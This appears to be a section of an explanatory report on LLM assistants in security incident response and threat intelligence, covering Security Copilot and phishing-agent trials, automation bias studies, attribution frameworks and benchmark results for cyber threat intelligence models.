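### Summaries written by a model alone and with an analyst

Evidence from outside Microsoft is thinner. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, by Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, reports experiments with 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents. Six of the seven researchers work at Google, so the study is not independent of companies that sell such assistants. It concerned the last step of responding to an incident, when an analyst summarises the findings for managers, auditors and lawyers. Like readers of a threat intelligence report, they act on the document and mostly can't check it.

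The researchers compared summaries that a model wrote alone with summaries that an analyst and a model produced together. Hahn and colleagues, who discuss the results, say the automatic summaries often left out critical details or introduced factual errors. Working jointly with a model could reduce effort and make the summaries more readable and consistent.

The grader in Microsoft's trials would have penalised the omissions but not the factual errors, so the trials' fact counts are compatible with Kramer and colleagues' less favourable view of unedited summaries.

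Joint work may help less when the analyst doesn't already know the material. An analyst who has just handled an incident can see what the draft has missed, but the freight analyst couldn't tell what was missing from a summary of a vendor's report she hadn't read.

University researchers have had difficulty running their own trials in working SOCs. Banstola and colleagues judged controlled experiments infeasible at the university SOC because they wanted to minimize disruption to the analysts. The time savings they reported for the Companion therefore rest partly on analysts' guesses, and Microsoft's participants were poor at making such guesses.

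### Errors in threat intelligence work

Trials measure people and assistants together, so tests of models on their own help show which errors reach the analyst. Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, tested four models on material from a working threat intelligence team: GPT-4o, o3-mini, and versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with extra training on security tasks. OpenAI has since replaced all of the underlying models, so the differences between tasks matter more than the exact scores.

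The first task was to pick out which of 488 articles were worth an analyst's time. Working from short descriptions, GPT-4o found 99% of the useful articles (its recall), but only 36% of the articles it accepted were useful (its precision). These percentages would result if 99 of the articles were useful and GPT-4o accepted 98 of them, along with 175 that were not.

Without the full articles, GPT-4o would have cut an analyst's reading from 488 articles to 273 and missed only one relevant article. The o3-mini model was stricter, leaving 226 articles to read but missing nine relevant ones. GPT-4o became less selective when given the full articles, accepting 326, including all 99 relevant ones. None of these filters could replace the analyst's own decision about what to discard.

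The models did better at extracting indicators. Between 82% and 88% of the indicators extracted by the three larger models were correct, compared with 69% for the smaller trained model. The errors can be hard to spot. In one example, a model labelled the identifier of a software code change as the hash of a malicious file. Both are random-looking 40-character strings, so only the surrounding text or a database lookup would reveal the mistake. The main results give no figure for indicators that the models missed.

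The models were poor at matching behaviour to ATT&CK techniques. Only 28% of the techniques that GPT-4o proposed were right, and it found just 23% of those that the experts had identified. o3-mini had the best precision, at 35%, and the extra training didn't help. Some of these errors may be defensible, since experts can disagree about a label, as they might over the freight company's database server, but such disagreement can hardly account for seven wrong labels in ten. Other mistakes were clear, such as when one model gave a technique's number with the name of a different technique. An analyst can catch that in seconds by looking up the number.

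The models also wrote better accounts of how an attack happened than of who carried it out. On a five-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4o scored 3.5 for the cause of an incident and 1.5 for the description of the attacker, while o3-mini scored 4.6 and 3.7. A language model graded the accounts, after the researchers adjusted it until it agreed with human experts more than 95% of the time. The paper also reports a large improvement in how the trained version of GPT-4o described attackers, but that version's six scores match o3-mini's to within 0.001. The improvement is doubtful because the match looks like a copying error.

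GPT-4o's descriptions of attackers were often correct but very short. The experts wanted a group's past campaigns, usual victims and aims, but got one sentence. An analyst can immediately see that such an answer is incomplete. A longer answer from a newer model doesn't look incomplete, but Vasan and colleagues' tests suggest that it isn't necessarily better supported.

In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) ran three then state-of-the-art models on 350 threat intelligence reports. The models didn't perform well enough on reports of realistic length. They were also inconsistent and overconfident, which a single score can hide. An analyst who repeats a question may get a different answer. Because an overconfident model is right less often than its own confidence suggests, a team can't simply check the answers it marks as doubtful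 and accept the rest.

Showing the models a few worked examples, or training them further, only partly helped. Newer models have since replaced them and may make fewer mistakes, but they would still need separate testing for overconfidence, because a model can become more accurate and more certain at the same time.

### What analysts did with wrong verdicts

The freight calculation assumed that the analyst would miss 30% of the errors in a summary and 40% of those in an attribution. One of Microsoft's trials measured the share of errors that analysts missed in a different task. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, asked 167 security analysts to each sort 25 emails into malicious and harmless. Microsoft employees had reported the emails as suspicious, and the analysts earned more for being fast and accurate.

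The trial is the source of the claim, mentioned earlier, that Microsoft's phishing agent finds 6.5 times more malicious alerts than people do alone. It actually measured malicious emails found per minute of an analyst's time. In Microsoft's sample, 11 of 93 reported emails were malicious. Analysts without the agent had to review both malicious and harmless emails, while the calculation for analysts with the agent counted only the emails it had flagged. An analyst who opens mostly malicious emails will find more of them per minute. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to this shorter queue and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. With a less accurate agent and a higher share of malicious emails, the gain fell from 6.5 times to 3.1.

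The agent made no mistakes on those 93 emails, so Bono had to create wrong verdicts to see how analysts would respond to them. He marked malicious emails as harmless and attached to each an explanation that the agent had written for a similar harmless email. Each analyst's queue contained one of these false clearances and one harmless email presented as if the agent had judged it malicious.

| What the agent decided | Analysts who saw its verdict | Analysts working without it |
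|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged a malicious email | 88% agreed | 82% reached the same verdict |
| Correctly cleared a harmless email | 86% agreed | 65% reached the same verdict |
| Wrongly flagged a harmless email | 54% made the same mistake | 48% made the same mistake |
| Wrongly cleared a malicious email | 46% made the same mistake | 17% made the same mistake |

When the agent wrongly flagged a harmless email, its verdict had little effect on analysts, since the gap between 54% and 48% could easily be due to chance. But when it wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw the verdict were nearly three times as likely to let the email through, although the researchers had told them that about one in 20 of its "not malicious" verdicts was wrong.

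By the trial's own scoring, seeing the agent's verdicts still helped analysts overall. A typical queue held 19 emails that the agent had correctly cleared and one that it had wrongly cleared. Seeing the verdicts prevented about four false alarms among the 19 (19 × 0.21), but added an average of 0.29 missed attacks from the other one. The verdicts therefore do more harm than good only if a missed attack is at least 14 times as bad as a false alarm. The trial's scoring treated it as four times as bad. That ratio may be too low for one phishing email among thousands, and it is certainly too low for an intrusion like the freight company's.

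Bono concludes that analysts shouldn't spend time on emails the agent has cleared, since they mostly agree with it anyway. But in the same data, analysts who saw no verdict caught 83% of the malicious emails in question, so a company could instead have people examine a sample of cleared emails without showing them the agent's verdict.

The 29-point gap may not come entirely from the verdict. Analysts with the agent also saw their emails in a different order, with flagged emails first and cleared ones, including the false clearance, after them. After a run of harmless emails, anyone might expect the next to be harmless. A third group saw the same order without verdicts, which could have separated the two effects, but the paper doesn't report how often that group missed the falsely cleared emails. Each analyst also saw only one false clearance, so the 46% represents about 26 people.

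The trial was also too short to show whether analysts become more careful after an agent misleads them, or less careful after it gives a hundred correct verdicts. Microsoft's studies of live operations covered about six months each, but they recorded how quickly incidents closed and how often they reopened, and did not independently check whether the conclusions were correct.

None of these trials tested attribution, the task of identifying an attacker. An attribution trial would be harder to build because the correct answers are harder to establish. Microsoft's experts could determine which of the 93 emails were malicious by examining the links and attachments. Researchers studying attribution would need intrusions whose perpetrators have since been reliably identified, perhaps through an arrest or a confession. They would also have to avoid famous cases, because the answers may be in the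 model's training data and analysts may remember them from the news.

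## How over-reliance develops

In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts often let a malicious email through because an agent had cleared it. Psychologists call the underlying tendency automation bias, in which people favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence or miss what the system did not flag.

An error of commission means acting on a wrong output. Suppose an assistant labels the attackers' use of PowerShell at the freight company as T1059.003, the ATT&CK number for a different Windows command tool. The analyst could catch the mistake by checking the number, but she copies it into her report. Another freight company then searches its logs for the wrong tool, finds nothing and concludes that nobody has attacked it.

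An error of omission means missing something because the assistant didn't mention it. Suppose the logs also show that someone else entered the booking system two weeks earlier with a stolen password. The assistant's summary covers only the malware, so the analyst reports one intrusion when there were two. This error is harder to catch because every sentence in the summary is true.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, defines errors by what the system displayed, not by the harm that followed. Under its definitions, an analyst who wrongly accepts an explicit "not malicious" verdict commits an error of commission, even though the result is a missed attack.

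People can also make the opposite error, under-reliance, by rejecting a correct output. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the combat system on the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected its output and shot the plane down. In the freight case, an assistant might correctly point out that several gangs rent the same malware, and an analyst who dislikes the tool might ignore the warning and name the wrong gang. A team could eliminate over-reliance by always ignoring its assistant, so judging how well it uses the assistant requires the rates of both errors.

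### How analysts come to skip checks

In an interview with Thurner and colleagues, a SOC manager predicted how careful users could become careless. People see a language model work in daily life and then in security operations, the manager said, so at some point "they skip the review, because it's easier, right?" They would then skip it again, and the model would gradually make more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

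The invented figures for the freight analyst's summaries show why the prediction is plausible. One summary in ten contained a significant error, and she missed 30% of those errors when she checked, so she would notice an error in seven summaries out of 100. The chance that her first ten summaries would all look correct to her is 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%. In that case, at ten minutes a check, she would have spent 100 minutes without finding an error.

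Suppose she now checks only one summary in five. The next 100 summaries still contain about ten errors, but on average she checks only two of the faulty ones and notices 1.4 errors. To her, the error rate appears to have fallen from 7% to 1.4%, although the assistant hasn't changed. Because she checks less, she sees fewer of the errors that would have given her a reason to keep checking, and the number of faulty summaries that reach readers rises from three in 100 to between eight and nine.

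Readers could supply that evidence by reporting mistakes, but threat intelligence analysts often get no feedback. The drift could therefore go further in their work than in a SOC, where someone is more likely to discover a wrong conclusion.

Skipping the check on a minor summary for a colleague can be reasonable, as the earlier calculation showed. The danger is that analysts make a habit of it and also skip the check on attributions that the company will act on.

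Greater accuracy can also make the problem worse. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. If a new version of the freight analyst's assistant made half as many errors but she stopped checking its summaries, five faulty summaries in 100 would reach readers instead of the original three. Over-reliance wouldn't matter if errors never occurred, as one engineer in the Thurner interviews argued, but a nearly perfect assistant still makes some and gives analysts little practice at finding them.

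Nobody seems to have followed threat intelligence analysts long enough to observe over-reliance develop from start to finish. The study of the university SOC comes closest, since one analyst there eventually stopped working tickets without the Companion. But the study didn't measure whether analysts checked the Companion's drafts less carefully as the months passed.

### Why practitioners think it happens

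Over-reliance received the highest risk rating in almost all of Thurner and colleagues' interviews, ahead of hallucination. The interviewer had raised both risks with the participants, which may have made them seem more pressing. A few practitioners admitted they didn't always verify a model's output. The true number may be higher, because people tend to overstate how careful they are.

Participants attributed over-reliance to seven human factors. Thurner and colleagues labeled many of the claims in their paper as experienced or anticipated, but they didn't label these factors individually. The last column is therefore based on related statements elsewhere in the interviews.

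| Factor | How it contributes to over-reliance | Experienced or anticipated? |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts who know less about the subject trust suggestions more than senior colleagues do | Not recorded |
| Familiarisation | Constant use weakens the ability to check independently | Anticipated, in an analyst's warning about lost skills |
| Normalisation | Growing trust gradually turns into uncritical acceptance | Anticipated, in the manager's account of skipped reviews |
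| Time pressure | A heavy workload makes the model's answer an attractive shortcut | Not recorded |
| Burnout and fatigue | Exhausted analysts have less capacity for critical thought | Not recorded |
| Presentation bias | A coherent explanation makes a wrong answer convincing | Experienced, by an engineer who had seen sound reasoning accompany wrong answers |
| Identification | Analysts who share a decision with an AI system feel less accountable for it | Not recorded |

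The lapses were real, so participants had presumably experienced some of the unrecorded factors too. But people often misjudge the causes of their own behaviour. An analyst who blames time pressure may have skipped a check because the last 20 checks had found nothing.

The same interviews show why practitioners now worry more about missed attacks than about false alarms. Conventional detection tools raise far too many alarms, and analysts spend much of the day dismissing them. The work is tiring, but a person at least looks at the alarms. If a model sorts them first, nobody may look at the ones it discards. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." For many participants, missing attacks this way was still a fear about the future.

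Threat intelligence analysts face the same risk when a model chooses what they read. An analyst who read only the articles o3-mini selected in Chen and colleagues' tests would have missed nine relevant ones.

### Pathologists who abandoned correct answers

To measure over-reliance, researchers need to know what a person would have answered without the machine. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with predictions from an image-recognition model. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

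An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because a common method of DNA sequencing requires at least that share of tumour cells. Suppose the true share was 20% and an expert working alone estimated 15%, which was correct. If the expert then saw the model's estimate of 40% and changed their own to 30%, they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

The experts made 560 assessments with the model's help (28 × 20). In 67 of them, they moved to the model's side of the threshold. These changes corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 to get an automation bias rate of about 7%.

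The 7% is not directly comparable with the 46% of analysts who accepted a false clearance in the phishing trial, because the two figures have different denominators. The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where this kind of error was impossible because the model was right or the expert was wrong from the start. The 46% covers only emails that the agent had wrongly cleared.

The 7% could also be too high. Estimates of tumour cells vary considerably. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without the model, so some of the 38 answers might have changed anyway.

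The model still improved the experts' estimates overall. Their average distance from the true value fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Estimates could improve on average even with more new errors than corrections, because a small move to the wrong side of the 25% line counted as an error, while a large improvement that didn't cross the line didn't count as a correction. A laboratory that tracked only average accuracy would have missed the 38 errors.

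Time pressure didn't change how often experts gave up a correct answer, which happened in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without a countdown. The resulting wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Chance could explain that gap, since there were only 19 cases in each condition and they varied widely.

A second measure gives firmer evidence that time pressure matters. It records how far each expert moved towards the model:

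reliance = |final − own| ÷ (|final − own| + |final − model|)

Here "own" is the expert's unaided estimate, "model" is the prediction, and "final" is the expert's estimate after seeing it. The score is 0 for an expert who ignored the model and 1 for one who adopted its answer. An expert who said 20% alone and 30% after seeing a prediction of 40% would score 0.5. The average score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.017).

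Moving about halfway towards independent advice makes sense when the advice is roughly as good as one's own judgement, so a score of 0.5 is not in itself a sign of bias. However, the experts also moved towards the model when its advice was poor, although not as far.

Experts with more years in the job relied less on the model, which supports one of the practitioners' explanations. The results also suggest that confidence is a poor safeguard against over-reliance. Experts felt more confident with the model than without it, and those who were more confident in an assisted answer tended to have relied on the model more. An analyst who feels sure of an attribution after using an assistant may feel sure because of the assistant.

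Pathologists, like threat intelligence analysts, are professionals judging familiar material, so the experiment is good evidence that expertise doesn't prevent over-reliance. The 7% figure doesn't apply to analysts, however, because the pathologists gave a number for an image, sometimes within ten seconds, while an analyst weighs documents over hours or days and gets fluent prose from the assistant. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure in real laboratories comes from the number of cases, not from a countdown.

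The pathologists had also made their own judgement before they saw the model's output. An analyst who reads an assistant's draft before the evidence has no earlier judgement to abandon, so this method couldn't count her errors.

### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether knowing about AI protects people from relying on it too much. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. Most then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

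People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The figure was 25% for those with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know a little about AI become overconfident about it, while those who know more see its limits. The 16% is the least certain figure because it comes from a fitted curve and few participants had that much background. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

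A bigger problem is that changing an answer may be sensible. Participants got an average of 2.65 of five practice aircraft right, and guessing would have averaged 2.5. People who are close to guessing lose little by accepting advice. A trained analyst reading a sandbox report has much more to lose, so the percentages are weak evidence of how she would respond to advice.

The shape of the curve may be more relevant, because people near the middle relied on AI most. Another engineer in the Thurner interviews used language models daily but admitted to not fully understanding them, which would probably put that person near the middle. This is only a guess, since the survey measured general familiarity with AI and not experience with a work tool.

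Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets changed their answers less often in both sets of rates the paper gives (14% against 23%, and 6.5% against 11.6%). They also changed their answers more often for a thoroughly tested adviser (8.5%) than for one still in testing (4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

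The researchers suggest that military training and exposure to AI may have helped the cadets. A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that the cadets needed less advice because they were better at the task. They identified 77% of practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public.

On the easier aircraft, members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of all trials. Only about half of the recommendations were wrong, so people followed roughly 18% of the wrong ones. As in the pathology experiment, the lower figure includes many trials where this error couldn't happen because the advice was correct.

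The cadets' response to testing is the most useful result for a threat intelligence team because it suggests that trained people can adjust their reliance to an adviser's record. But analysts first need to know that record, and they can't work out from a vendor's overall accuracy figure how often its assistant gets an attribution right.

### Whether explanations and citations help

Experiments with people only partly support the practitioners' hope that seeing an assistant's reasoning and sources would protect them from over-reliance. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, summarise research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Kahn and colleagues similarly report that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can encourage misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about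 AI.

The condition about easy checking explains why a citation can protect an analyst in one task and mislead her in another. Suppose the assistant extracts the attackers' domain from a sandbox report and links to the exact line. Finding the domain among thousands of events might take her an hour, but she can check the cited line in seconds, so she can easily catch an invented domain.

Now suppose the assistant writes that the extortion gang carried out the attack and cites the vendor's blog. She opens the blog and confirms that it ties the malware to the gang. This check is also quick, but it only shows what the vendor wrote. To find out whether the gang attacked the freight company, she would still have to do most of the original task. The danger is that opening the link feels like checking the attribution. Citations also don't reveal omissions, because the assistant can't cite a source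 for an intrusion it never mentioned.

The pathologists also had explanations. Their screens marked the cells the model had detected and showed examples to explain its reasoning, but the pathologists still accepted some of its errors. Checking the marks cell by cell would have taken about as long as counting the cells, so the explanations didn't make checking much easier than doing the task. The experiment can't show whether the explanations helped a little, because everyone who saw the model's predictions also saw the explanations.

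Liu and Gao's own experiment tested language models, not people. The models looked for security flaws in code using notes from an automated analysis tool. Some notes were false assurances, which listed a safety check that the code didn't contain, and others were false alarms, which listed an existing check as missing. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed the false alarms in 80% of its answers but the false assurances in only 28%.

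The model could find both kinds of mistake. When the researchers asked it to verify each note separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. But printing the relevant line of code beside a false assurance didn't help, even though the line contradicted the note. Liu and Gao suggest that the model looks for the problem an alarm describes but takes an assurance as a reason to stop looking. Most of the 11 model configurations they tested showed a similar pattern.

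These results matter mostly for how assistants work. If a reputation service wrongly lists the attackers' domain as harmless, the model that writes the answer may use that result without checking it. The analyst then reads a reassuring sentence with a genuine citation and may accept it too. The results are not direct evidence about human psychology, although the phishing trial found a similar imbalance: a false clearance misled analysts much more than a false alarm did.

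### Loss of skill

Some practitioners fear that long use of language models will leave analysts unable to check any answer properly. One analyst asked Thurner and colleagues, "How many people can still read a conventional map nowadays?" The same analyst expected the problem to get "exponentially worse over time", until a SOC had a generation of analysts who couldn't work without language models. No interviewee reported that this had already happened.

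Research elsewhere gives the fear some support. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies that found weaker skills, less critical thinking and less vigilance for abnormalities with sustained AI use. The paper attributes these declines to people handing over demanding work, which gives them fewer chances to look for evidence and consider other views, and so to learn how to judge the result.

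The studies measured different things, and some are only distantly related to professional skill. In one, people who wrote essays with a language model had less connectivity between brain regions. This suggests they were thinking differently during the task, but it doesn't establish that they later wrote worse essays without help. Another study, which Liu and Gao cite, is closer to an analyst's work. It found that fluent assistance with knowledge work gave people a strong sense of understanding but the least learning.

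The strongest test for threat intelligence would measure analysts' unaided work before and after a long period with an assistant, and compare them with colleagues who had worked without one. The Security Copilot trials couldn't make this comparison because they measured people's performance with the product on a single occasion.

Losing skill would be particularly harmful if skill helps protect people from over-reliance. The more experienced pathologists relied less on the model, and Rosbach and colleagues cite an earlier study in which less experienced doctors were more likely to change a diagnosis when a computer disagreed. If constant use weakened an analyst's judgement, she would catch fewer of the assistant's errors and have even less reason to distrust it.

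Experienced analysts can fall back on what they learned before they had an assistant, but junior analysts may never learn it. One engineer in the Thurner interviews liked that juniors could ask a searchable assistant their questions, because it left senior staff more time for important work. A junior who asks the assistant whether the extortion gang was responsible gets an answer in a minute. But a senior colleague might have asked who else rents the malware, and the junior would have learned to ask that next time.

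## How a suggested attribution pulls an analyst's judgement

A careful attribution can take months, but an assistant can suggest one within a minute. If the freight analyst asks who might have sent the fake invoice, the assistant may say the intrusion is "consistent with" the extortion gang. She then does the rest of her work with that name in mind.

### From a cluster to a named group

Unit 42, the threat research team of the US security company Palo Alto Networks, has published the framework it follows before naming an attacker. Wilhoit and Falcone presented it in *From clusters to actors* at an industry conference in September 2025. The framework has three stages (activity cluster, temporary group and named group), and each requires more evidence than the one before.

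A cluster usually needs at least two related events and a written reason to think the link is more than coincidence. The three freight intrusions would qualify. Unit 42 would label the cluster CL-CRI followed by a number, where CRI stands for crime.

The analysts must be confident that a single actor is responsible before they promote a cluster to a temporary group, and they normally watch the activity for at least six months. They examine the exact commands and settings the attackers used, not just the general ATT&CK techniques. They study how the attackers register domains and rent servers, compare the timing of the activity with outside events, and check whether the victims share a weakness that any opportunist could have exploited. They also look for contradictions, such as a sudden change of methods, which may mean that two actors are involved.

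Naming a group requires high confidence and strong evidence from several reliable sources, with multiple items each on the adversary, its infrastructure, its capabilities and its victims. A review board with members from several research teams discusses the case first, and any public statement must include the team's level of confidence. This process can take years. Unit 42 described malware called Bookworm in 2015 but did not finish linking it to a group called Stately Taurus until 2025.

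The analysts give each item of evidence a letter from A to F for the reliability of its source and a number from 1 to 6 for its credibility, with A and 1 the best. The team's own monitoring data starts at A. A network address starts at 4, "doubtfully true", because many unrelated services can share an address and its users change quickly. An analyst can give it a better score if, for instance, the address is written into the malware's configuration and the malware is actively using it.

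The freight company doesn't have six months or a review board, so its analyst would probably stop at the cluster. In the terms Rid and Buchanan used in 2015, even naming a group may answer only the operational question of who ran the campaign, and not the strategic question of who is responsible for it and why.

Describing activity as "consistent with" a named group skips most of this process. The phrase rests on the kind of similarity that is enough to start a cluster, but naming a group is the last step in Unit 42's framework.

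### How little "consistent with" narrows the field

A match with a group's known behaviour helps identify the group only if other groups behave differently. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) found that only 34% of the 152 groups in ATT&CK had a technique that no other group used.

The freight intrusion shows the problem. Its opening steps correspond to the four techniques that the most groups share.

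| Step in the freight intrusion | ATT&CK technique | Groups that use it | Share of ATT&CK's 152 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee opens a malicious file | T1204.002 | 79 | 52% |
| The attackers bring in malware from outside | T1105 | 76 | 50% |
| The invoice arrives as an email attachment | T1566.001 | 72 | 47% |
| A script starts PowerShell | T1059.001 | 69 | 45% |

Saha and colleagues divide these counts by all 807 groups in the two catalogues and so report shares below 10%. But Malpedia doesn't record techniques, so 152 is the better base.

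If the extortion gang always used PowerShell and 45% of other groups did, PowerShell would be only about 2.2 times as likely to appear in an attack by the gang as in one by another group (1 ÷ 0.45). The analyst can't simply multiply four such figures, because the techniques tend to occur together. For example, a group that emails malicious attachments also needs somebody to open them.

Software identifies groups better, but less well than it first appears. In ATT&CK, 73% of groups had a program that no other group used, but in the larger Malpedia only 24% did. When Saha and colleagues combined techniques, software and exploited security flaws from both catalogues, then added techniques from the underlying reports, 64% of groups still had nothing unique to them. Some of those groups may have distinctive habits that nobody has reported, and some habits may look unique only because nobody has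 reported them in other groups.

Uneven reporting also biases attribution towards well-known groups. Lazarus, which the US government ties to North Korea, has 92 techniques in ATT&CK, more than any other group, while a quarter of groups have seven or fewer. A randomly chosen intrusion is more likely to fit a profile of 92 techniques than one of seven, whoever carried it out.

### Anchoring and the weight of advice

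Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people spin a wheel and then estimate what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. UXmatters' *The Anchoring Effect in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026) reports that people who saw the wheel stop at 65 gave a median estimate of 45%, while those who saw it stop at 10 gave 25%. They knew that the wheel had nothing to do with the question. Tversky and Kahneman called this anchoring. People start from the number they have seen and usually don't adjust far enough away from it.

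UXmatters argues that any AI product runs a version of this experiment if it shows a recommendation before users have formed their own view. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because the wheel carried no information about Africa, whereas an assistant that has searched a threat database may have found something the analyst doesn't know. An analyst who moves towards good advice is behaving sensibly, and Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, questions whether the term "anchoring bias" applies at all.

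A different kind of anchoring may matter more in attribution. Collins describes a 2022 paper in which Rastogi and colleagues proposed that people stop exploring alternatives once an AI system gives them an answer. If the assistant names the extortion gang, the analyst will probably open the gang's profile and look for matches. She will find some, because the techniques in the table are so common. She may never open the profiles of the other groups that match equally well.

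Researchers measure the numerical kind of anchoring with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 40% chance the gang was responsible. The assistant puts it at 80%, and she settles on 65%. The weight is (65 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40) = 0.625, so she moved five-eighths of the way to the assistant's figure. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

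For comparison, Rosbach and colleagues note that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards someone else's advice, which is a weight of about 0.3. General practitioners who received an AI system's estimate of a patient's cancer risk gave it an average weight of 0.54. In Rosbach and colleagues' own experiment, pathologists gave the model's figure almost as much weight as their own first estimate. As with the reliance score, a weight of about 0.5 is generally reasonable if the advice is independent.

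The weight of advice is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. It also doesn't show whether the change improved the estimate. But unlike the reliance score in the pathology experiment, it shows the direction of the change. If the analyst distrusted the assistant and went from 40% down to 30%, the weight of advice would be −0.25. The reliance score would be 10 ÷ (10 + 50), or 0.17, which looks like a small step towards the assistant.

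Calculating the weight of advice requires a record of the analyst's first estimate, which she can't reliably reconstruct after reading the assistant's answer. Tversky and Kahneman avoided this problem by giving different numbers to different people and comparing the groups. An analyst working alone on one intrusion has no comparison group, so without that record she can't tell how far the suggestion moved her.

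### Counting the same evidence twice

An analyst can also end up too confident through a mistake about sources. Suppose that before looking at the malware she puts the chance that the gang was responsible at 30%. The malware evidence is four times as likely to appear if the gang did it as if someone else did. Bayes' rule combines the two figures as odds:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is

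A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying the odds by four gives 12 to 7, which is a 63% chance (12 ÷ 19). On the US government's scale, she would write that the gang was "likely" to be responsible.

She then gives the same malware report to the assistant and gets the same conclusion, that the evidence points to the gang. If she treats this as a second source, she multiplies by four again. The odds become 48 to 7, or 87%, and she changes her wording to "very likely", though she has learned nothing new about the intrusion. If a colleague then runs the same report through their assistant and she counts that result too, the odds reach 192 to 7, or 96%, which is "almost certain".

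A second reading can still help, because she may have misjudged how strong the evidence is. If the assistant points out a rare setting in the malware that she overlooked, she might decide that the evidence is eight times as likely if the gang was responsible, rather than four. She should then replace the four with an eight, which makes the odds 24 to 7, or 77%, still "likely". Even if she fully accepts the assistant's stronger reading, her figure is ten points lower than if she had counted the evidence twice.

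The mistake would also distort the scores in Unit 42's framework. Its best credibility score, 1, is for information that other independent sources confirm, while plausible but unconfirmed information gets a 2. An assistant whose only source is the vendor's blog can't independently confirm the blog's claim. But the analyst may not notice that the assistant's answer comes from the blog, because the assistant phrases the claim differently and may cite a news article based on the blog.

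If the assistant retrieves something new, such as a registration record for the attackers' domain, the analyst can count that record once as separate evidence. She therefore needs to know what evidence supports each claim, which she can't learn from the assistant's overall verdict.

Learning that two sources are really one should stop an analyst from counting the same evidence twice. It may not undo the anchoring, since the people who spun the wheel were anchored by its number even though they knew it was irrelevant.

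### How models come to name the wrong group

How often models name the right group varies between tests. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, compares two, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench.

| Model | CTI-Bench, exact group | CTI-Bench, related groups also accepted | AthenaBench, exact group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 86% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 94% | 47% |
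| Llama-3.3 | 44% | 70% | 0% |

The audit attributes the gaps between the tests to their scoring rules. For GPT-5.4, accepting related groups as correct explains 12 points, though naming a related group in a report would still be an error. But the 74% and the 33% both come from strict scoring, so the questions presumably differ too. A vendor could quote either figure accurately, and neither shows how the model would do on the freight case.

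Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, studied why models make mistakes in threat intelligence. They tested general models such as GPT-5 and security-specialised models on a wide range of tasks, then sorted the failures using human and automated review. Some errors came from superficial similarities, some from contradictory sources, and some from cases unlike those the model had learned from.

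In one of their examples, a security agent linked suspicious traffic from a financial network in Eastern Europe to malware called QakBot because the indicators looked similar, but the servers belonged to a different malware operation, IcedID. Their account of the 2023 attacks on MOVEit, a file-transfer program, includes a similar mistake. An attribution to a group called Silence rested on a tool associated with that group, but later evidence pointed only to another group, Cl0p. The freight analyst's assistant could make the same mistake with the rented malware.

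A model can also connect names just because they appear in the same text. A vendor's blog about the malware found at the freight company might list five gangs that have used it and mention a sixth for comparison. Software that retrieves the whole passage may present all six as equally relevant. Meng and colleagues suggest labelling each name's role in the incident before giving the text to the model, and rejecting any attribution based only on two names appearing in the same report.

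Models may also favour familiar groups. Meng and colleagues found that models handled regions and languages poorly when the training text contained little about them, and one of their proposed remedies is to warn the model explicitly about naming common threat actors. They didn't measure how often models named a famous group instead of an obscure one. Their findings and the uneven reporting that Saha and colleagues describe make such a bias plausible, but neither study demonstrates it directly.

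Meng and colleagues tested what a model's answer depends on by changing details such as the date, region or victim's industry and asking again. If the attribution changed, they flagged it as unreliable. Combining the answers from the altered versions improved scores on every task in their tests.

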